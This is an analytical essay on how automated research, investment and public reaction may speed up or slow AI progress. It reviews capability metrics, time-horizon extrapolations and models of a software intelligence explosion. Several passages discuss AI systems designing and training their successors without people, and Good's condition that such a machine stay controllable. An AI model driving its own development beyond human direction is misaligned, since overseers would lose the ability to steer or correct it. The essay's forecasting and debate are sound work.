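# Feedback loops and the pace of AI progress: automated research, investment and society

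## What sets the pace of AI progress

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, improve. For most of the field's history, people supplied nearly everything that progress needed, including the ideas, the code and the money for chips. AI now supplies part of this itself. Three feedback loops affect the pace, each a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. In the research loop, frontier models write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. In the investment loop, revenue from the models pays for more computing power. In the society loop, the models' growing abilities provoke reactions from companies, governments and the public, some of whom want development to speed up and some of whom want it to slow down.

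Experts disagree about where the loops lead. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the research loop for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The groups also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement. Still, much of the dispute depends on a few quantities that can be defined precisely.

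### What goes into a better model

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well. The final training run has three inputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation the run uses. Data is the text, code and, increasingly, scored practice tasks that the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into ability. Improving the algorithms takes two more inputs, researchers to look for better methods and experiment compute to test their ideas.

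*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of the research computing power at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024. The other 90% went to experimental training that did not directly shape any public product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

The inputs to AI progress have all been growing at once. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Data is harder to quantify, and AI now generates some of it. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by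 hand.

Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in algorithms by how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If better methods let a company match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The training time it takes to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and either 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole training process. The estimates vary widely partly because companies have disclosed little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

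More compute and better algorithms multiply:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

A company that doubles both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency gets a model that would have taken four times the compute under the old methods, so its effective compute has quadrupled. Suppose training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the total supply of chips. This is only a stand-in, since chips are also used to serve customers and run experiments. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold, and the two factors contribute roughly equally. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold instead, effective compute grows 33-fold, and algorithms account for about two thirds of the growth, measured in doublings.

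The split matters for the research loop because better research directly affects only one of the two factors. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold. With growth from chips unchanged, the tenfold gain in effective compute that used to take a year would take about eight months, rather than the six it would take if both factors doubled in speed.

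Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency is itself an approximation. Cunningham and colleagues report one set of estimates in which algorithmic efficiency in pretraining grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If some discoveries help only in large training runs, growth in algorithmic efficiency depends partly on growth in compute, and may not continue at the same rate if compute stops growing.

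### Two measures of capability

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. The resulting capabilities are harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the best models score near the top of any single test within one to three years, after which the test can no longer distinguish between them. The group therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and enough of these overlaps link an easy test from years ago to a hard one from this year. A model gets a higher ECI by doing well on the harder tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

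An ECI score has no meaning outside the scale. Epoch AI converts scores back into expected results on particular benchmarks, but a score of 150 doesn't show what job the model could do. The index also doesn't measure anything the benchmarks leave out. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which draws mostly on internal tests. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* warns against comparing AECI scores directly with the public ECI scores.

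METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expresses capability in human working time instead. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. METR put together 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid professionals to attempt them against the clock. An average of their successful times gives the length of each task, $t$. Models then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to each model's probability of success, $p(t)$:

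$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The number $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a model is equally likely to succeed or fail, the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

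A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the project. The tasks are also self-contained, with a clear goal and a score that a program can compute, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

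By 2026 the suite was also running short of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it came to regard any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. It therefore added much longer tasks, and some open-ended ones, for an update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

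Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that such tasks are few and that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The gap is likely due to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Such choices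 are a large part of research, so it is hard to infer the speed of the research loop from a time horizon.

There is dispute over how much tidy tasks overstate models' abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons on that real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because the benchmark horizons were converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR. The direction of the gap is less doubtful, since METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and OpenAI has acknowledged the same gap in its own data.

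### Generations and the time between them

Version numbers are a poor guide to progress, since a company can attach a new one to a large improvement or to a trivial one. A capability generation, by contrast, is a step of fixed size on some measure, say 20 ECI points or a tenfold increase in time horizon. The time between generations follows directly:

$$\text{interval} = \frac{\text{size of the step}}{\text{rate of progress}}$$

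GPT-5 scores 20 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was released about 14 months later, which gives a rate of about 1.4 points a month. At twice that rate, a 20-point generation would take seven months. More frequent releases don't shorten a generation if each one is proportionally smaller. A company that goes from one release a year to four, each with a quarter of the improvement, still takes just as long to gain 20 points.

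Frequent releases can make progress look faster on a trend line when nothing else has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by filling in daily values between releases and repeating the analysis, and still found a speed-up. Progress on the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks has been about two to three times faster among reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. A fourth index, built on a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training.

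Two consecutive releases are not enough to estimate the pace of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, and its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, up from five. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. But Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with anything from almost no improvement to nearly four doublings.

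Steps of "fixed size" also have a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units like a thermometer's, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people, and found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. Outside that flat range, the relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the problem matters less when comparing today's models. Still, a generation is fixed in size only relative to the measure that defines it.

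### A simple extrapolation

The time horizon must double about 2.6 times ($\log_2(167/27)$) to grow from 27 hours to a work-month of 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take nine to ten months, until September 2027. For most of the period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was nearer seven months. At that pace, the same growth would take about 18 months, until late spring 2028.

| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
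|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

These dates are rough, and they are more sensitive to the choice of doubling time than to errors in the measured horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, so at the faster pace it shifts each date by a little over four months. Switching between the two doubling times shifts the work-month date by nine months and the work-year date by 21. The analysis did not test whether METR's harder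 tasks attracted more capable people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

Such projections have a mixed record. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March Cotra thought this much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it does not strictly settle whether the forecast was right. Another early-2026 analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is almost the same as a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

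*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the same trend to the same milestones, describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast. The distinction is fair because a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes a constant doubling time, which a feedback loop could change.

### Three loops, three outcomes

In the research loop, more capable AI helps researchers find better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency and so yield still more capable AI. In the investment loop, AI that does more useful work earns more, and the earnings pay for inputs to AI development, such as chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider the investment loop "self-evidently already occurring" within single companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the research loop.

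The society loop can speed AI up or slow it down, and METR's chart of time horizons has probably added to the pressure in both directions. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart helped build support for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, and that it presumably also convinced many people that investing in AI would pay off. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it was urgent to pause frontier development or deliberately slow it.

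With any feedback loop that adds to progress, growth can fade, hold steady or accelerate. If a company's staff and chips stay fixed while its AI gets better at research, the difference shows in how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth is fading, and the loop still helps but by less and less. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is steady, or exponential. If each takes less time, growth is accelerating. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than new discoveries become harder to find. Steady growth would be something of a coincidence, because the two would have to balance exactly. The outcome can also change over time, for instance when AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits the overall pace.

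The historical trend is hard to interpret because staff and chips have grown too. A research loop that would fade by itself can look like steady exponential growth as long as companies keep doubling or tripling their staff and buying 3.3 times as many chips each year. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore reflect either a weak loop with ample investment or a strengthening loop with a shortage of some other input.

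Writers use "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" in different senses, which causes confusion. Some apply "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues note would cover almost every technology in human history. Others reserve it for AI research done entirely without humans, and others use it to mean accelerating AI progress. "Intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine smarter than people could design better machines. It might not, because even fully automated research can slow down if discoveries get harder quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time, while Toner and colleagues mean an extremely rapid, compounding acceleration.

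Below, "recursive self-improvement" refers loosely to the research loop, however strong or weak that loop is. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone and is large enough to compress years of progress into months.

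## The case that automated research will compound

The argument for an intelligence explosion began with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

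Good (1962) had sketched the route three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built and have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. Good used "explosive" to mean that development would be far faster than in any science before, which is a weaker claim than growth without limit. Good also allowed for a ceiling on machine intelligence, but thought there was probably none.

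Good's deduction supports a weaker conclusion than the word "unquestionably" suggests. If a machine beats every person at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any person could. But that is only one step, and an explosion needs many. Chalmers's *The Singularity* describes it as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent ones. Good's premises don't establish whether the later steps come faster or slower than the earlier ones. They also compare the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people work on improving computers.

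The mathematician Ray Solomonoff addressed both points with numerical estimates. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, distinguished three levels: a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability, a set of machines that could match the whole community of computer scientists, and machines with many times that community's capacity. He saw the main bottleneck as a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years to develop. He allowed about ten years after the first human-level machine to build 10,000 duplicates. Training the first would be expensive, but copying its memory into the next would cost very little.

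Solomonoff then modelled what the machines would do to the price of computing. Let $c$ be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with $c=1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

Money buys researchers, and cheaper computing buys more of them. More researchers in turn make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set the constant $A$ so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the pace at the time. Together the equations give

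$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}+R$$

The community's growth rate now depends on the square of its size, so for any positive $R$ the community reaches infinity at a finite date, and spending affects only when that happens. In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that the hardware for one human brain cost $10 million, which put 10,000 of them at $100 billion. After 40 years of falling prices, the 10,000 would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on more machines, the "infinity point" would arrive about 11 years later. With ten times that spending it would take under five years, and with a tenth, about 21.

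Solomonoff predicted that the community would grow at least 100-fold, but not to infinity. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption, because past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor, and nobody could know what would follow the ones already in view. The second equation also relies on the strong assumption that a community of a given size improves computing by the same percentage every year, however good the computers already are, so discoveries never get harder to find.

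### A workforce of copies

Solomonoff's loop depends on cheaper hardware, which takes money, factories and time to produce. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that better software alone might be enough to sustain such a loop.

The argument starts with AI taking over research tasks one by one. Even partial automation can help a great deal, because people move to the tasks that are left. If AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. The process ends with systems that can replace any remote research worker at a frontier company.

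At that point the company can multiply its workforce by copying the AI. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and once training ends the same chips can run copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, each producing about ten words a second. That number rises with the amount of computing power used for training. Under the usual rule for dividing this power between model size and data, a company with 100 times as much trains a model ten times larger on ten times the data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the chips that trained the model can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expect that by the time AI can do all of the research, the copies will match millions of top researchers.

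Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar number by a different calculation. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that output as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The paper's 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, so the two estimates are not fully independent. They also include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models.

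Both calculations assume that an AI researcher as good as a human expert will cost no more to run than current models do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this will be true at first. The earliest such systems may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people, about as many researchers as frontier companies already employ.

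Better models would soon enlarge the automated workforce, because each copy would do better work and more efficient software would let more copies run on the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months with humans doing the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace, efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The larger workforce would also speed up the efficiency gains, and Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that efficiency would then double every month or two.

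None of this involves new chips, but researchers need chips for experiments, and a fixed supply could hold them back. Eth and Davidson think that better software would allow more experiments on the same chips. Efficiency gains that reduce the compute needed to train a model also reduce the compute needed to run an experiment. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could check every design for bugs beforehand and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as giving an already trained model better instructions and tools.

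Eth and Davidson also see plenty of room for algorithms to improve. They estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly $10^{26}$. If a brain can learn to do research with so much less computation, better algorithms might let a machine do the same.

They still have doubts about what would happen with a fixed supply of computing power. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period in which researchers measured software progress, and it may have caused much of that progress. Each increase in scale may also have made easy discoveries possible that nobody had looked for before, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing.

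Training time could also slow progress, because a large run can take months. If the first run after full automation took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But shortening the runs uses up part of each efficiency gain, which leaves less for making the next model more capable.

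### When a growing workforce is not enough

Replacing a few thousand researchers with millions would speed up progress once, but nothing so far shows that progress would keep getting faster. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers just to sustain the same rate of progress. If AI research follows the same pattern, full automation could produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

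Eth and Davidson show how this can happen with a toy model in which progress consists of research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps rising by half each time, the doublings speed up until the model reaches infinite progress after eight months.

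Discoveries get harder in both versions. The difference is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice the work of the last. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research effort, $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. "Software" here includes gains in ability as well as efficiency. A smarter model counts as one doubling if it adds as much to research as twice the number of copies would. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next few look like this:

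| Returns to research ($r$) | Time for each of the first four doublings, in days | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 61, 122, 243 | slows quickly |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74 | slows |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | steady |
| 2 | 30, 22, 15, 11 | speeds up |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8 | speeds up quickly |

Progress can still be fast for a while even as it slows. At $r=0.7$, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to AI's yearly gains from software and hardware together. This improvement would also come when AI could already do all of the research.

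Eth and Davidson's best guess for $r$, based on historical evidence, was between 1 and 4, which they reduced to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last if $r$ were 0.5 and about 30% less time if it were 2, so their range includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion. They put the probability of an explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene to stop it.

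Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation that separates two things which $r$ combines. Let $A$ be the quality of the software and $E$ the effective amount of research labour:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. Under full automation, labour comes from the software itself. If the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, then $E=kA$ for some constant $k$, and the growth rate becomes

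$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises over time only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Solomonoff's second equation has the same form, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0$. His infinity point would still occur with some increase in difficulty, but not once $\beta$ reaches 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate, using one set of historical estimates for the exponents, that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data. It also uses a $\lambda$ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work.

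The assumption that labour grows in proportion to software quality is also shaky. It works for efficiency, since halving the cost of running a model allows twice as many copies. But it is much less clear how many average researchers a brilliant one is worth. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a genius. If so, gains in ability would strengthen the loop by more than the equation allows. After finishing his paper, Solomonoff similarly came to expect that a machine's scientific productivity would grow faster than its size, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know and separate people cannot.

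But economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion, software would double in weeks. Some problems also can't be solved until an earlier one has been, no matter how many researchers are available.

### The work still in human hands

This kind of acceleration requires full or nearly full automation. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They concede that productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues report no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, and no direct evidence on how much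 slow processes such as training runs would limit the pace.

The frontier AI company Anthropic makes this case in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. The essay says Claude is doing a growing share of AI development and argues that, with enough computing power, this trend leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor. It adds that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

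The essay considers three futures. Progress might stall, which Anthropic thinks unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off yet. AI might do most of the research while people choose the direction and judge the results, which is where Anthropic believes the evidence points. Or AI might build its successors without people. Clark goes further than the essay and puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

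According to Anthropic, Claude's main weakness is its judgement about what to work on. It can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic tested a small part of this judgement using 129 points in research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But the researcher had chosen badly at these points. Where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

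Anthropic thinks automated research could compound even if Claude never develops good research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. If people only set the direction, which is a small fraction of the work, each of them could steer far more research than before. In the essay, Anthropic calls the result "compounding acceleration".

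That conclusion goes further than the premise allows. Suppose setting direction takes 5% of the time in a research project and AI does everything else instantly. The project then runs 20 times faster, but better AI can't speed it up any further as long as people's part takes the same amount of time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic cites it too, having found that its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A 20-fold speed-up would be enormous, but if people keep the same share of the work, the effective workforce eventually stops growing while discoveries keep getting harder, so progress slows again. To sustain the acceleration, AI would also have to take over more and more of the choice of direction.

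## The case that progress will stay near its trend

Some people expect AI to keep improving very fast but doubt that automated research will lead to runaway progress. One is Naam, a futurist and novelist, who agrees in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve itself, and expects progress that few other technologies have matched. But he calculates that the research loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues more generally that predictions of runaway progress rest on assumptions about growth that their defenders have not adequately supported.

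Progress near the trend would still change a great deal. The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects with or without one. By November, he had come to doubt that the debate about AI safety should centre on an explosion (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

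### Loops that the trend already contains

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. The historical trend already includes the effects of these loops, so a forecast that extends the trend and adds a further speed-up for them would count them twice. Toner and colleagues report that observers disagree about researchers' current use of AI. Some see it as the start of Good's loop, while others see it as the ordinary use of tools in work that people still direct.

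Additional help from AI might not push progress above its trend, because research keeps getting harder. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year as long as research effort also triples, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assume. Suppose also that a company that used to triple its staff and experiment compute every year can now only double them. To keep efficiency tripling, AI has to make each unit of effort 1.5 times as productive after one year, 2.25 times after two and 3.4 times after three. Researchers could then truthfully report that AI had more than tripled their productivity, even though efficiency was growing no faster than before. Naam similarly suggests that the field may need better AI just to maintain its pace.

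This argument is weaker for the newest loop than for the older ones. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Most of the historical trend therefore includes almost no help from coding agents. Their contribution now adds to that trend, unless other inputs are growing more slowly than before or discoveries are getting harder to find at a faster rate.

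Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the research loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the ECI raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point.

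Naam uses the same model and finds a much larger gap, with the loop five to ten times too weak. Against the 15% threshold, that corresponds to a total gain of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points. Whether the loop falls slightly short or far short therefore depends largely on how much one believes the engineers. Both figures are also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points may bring larger gains than the average. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

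The trend has also already steepened once. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found faster progress on three of four measures. Epoch compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models was steeper and started with a one-off jump.

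That is a real break, but it doesn't look much like the effect of a research loop. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. A new training method can produce a steeper straight line, whereas a strengthening loop should keep bending the line upwards. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data don't rule out continuing acceleration. The fourth measure showed no break, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

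More recent evidence is harder to reconcile with the trend argument. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI assistance, though Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

### The slowest link

Even if AI does most of the work in a research project, it may not speed the project up by much, because the tasks follow one another and the remaining ones still take time. In a 100-day project, for example, researchers might spend 90 days writing code, analysing results and drafting the paper, and ten days deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. If AI did the 90 days of work instantly and the rest stayed the same, the project would still take ten days, a tenfold speedup at most.

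In general, if AI takes over a share $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the work AI doesn't do and the time AI needs for its own part both limit the total speedup.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI's part takes a tenth as long | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
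| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The slowest step could be human judgement, data or experiment compute, and later evidence suggests that it is sometimes compute. For AI research agents, it is often testing. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes agents that propose solutions far faster than they can evaluate them, since a proper test may require training a whole model. The paper adds a second model that ranks the proposals before they are run, so that the agent spends its budget on the most promising ones. This improved results without changing the agent, but each test still required as many resources as before.

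Such methods are one reply to the argument, since people can use cheap AI labour to save on whatever is scarce and so shorten the slow part of the chain. AI may also take over part of the remaining 10%. Even a tenfold speed-up would be a large departure from the trend, fitting a year of research into about five weeks. The slowest link is a good reason to doubt runaway acceleration, but progress could get much faster before reaching the limit that link sets.

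Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is doubtful for a related reason. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted him and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil traced much of their disagreement to how likely a software intelligence explosion is. An explosion would require the loop to continue through many orders of magnitude, perhaps delivering ten years of progress in six months, while computing power and the supply of real data stayed roughly fixed. Even if the loop started, a fixed input could stop it before it got that far. Erdil gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance within three years, but thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence.

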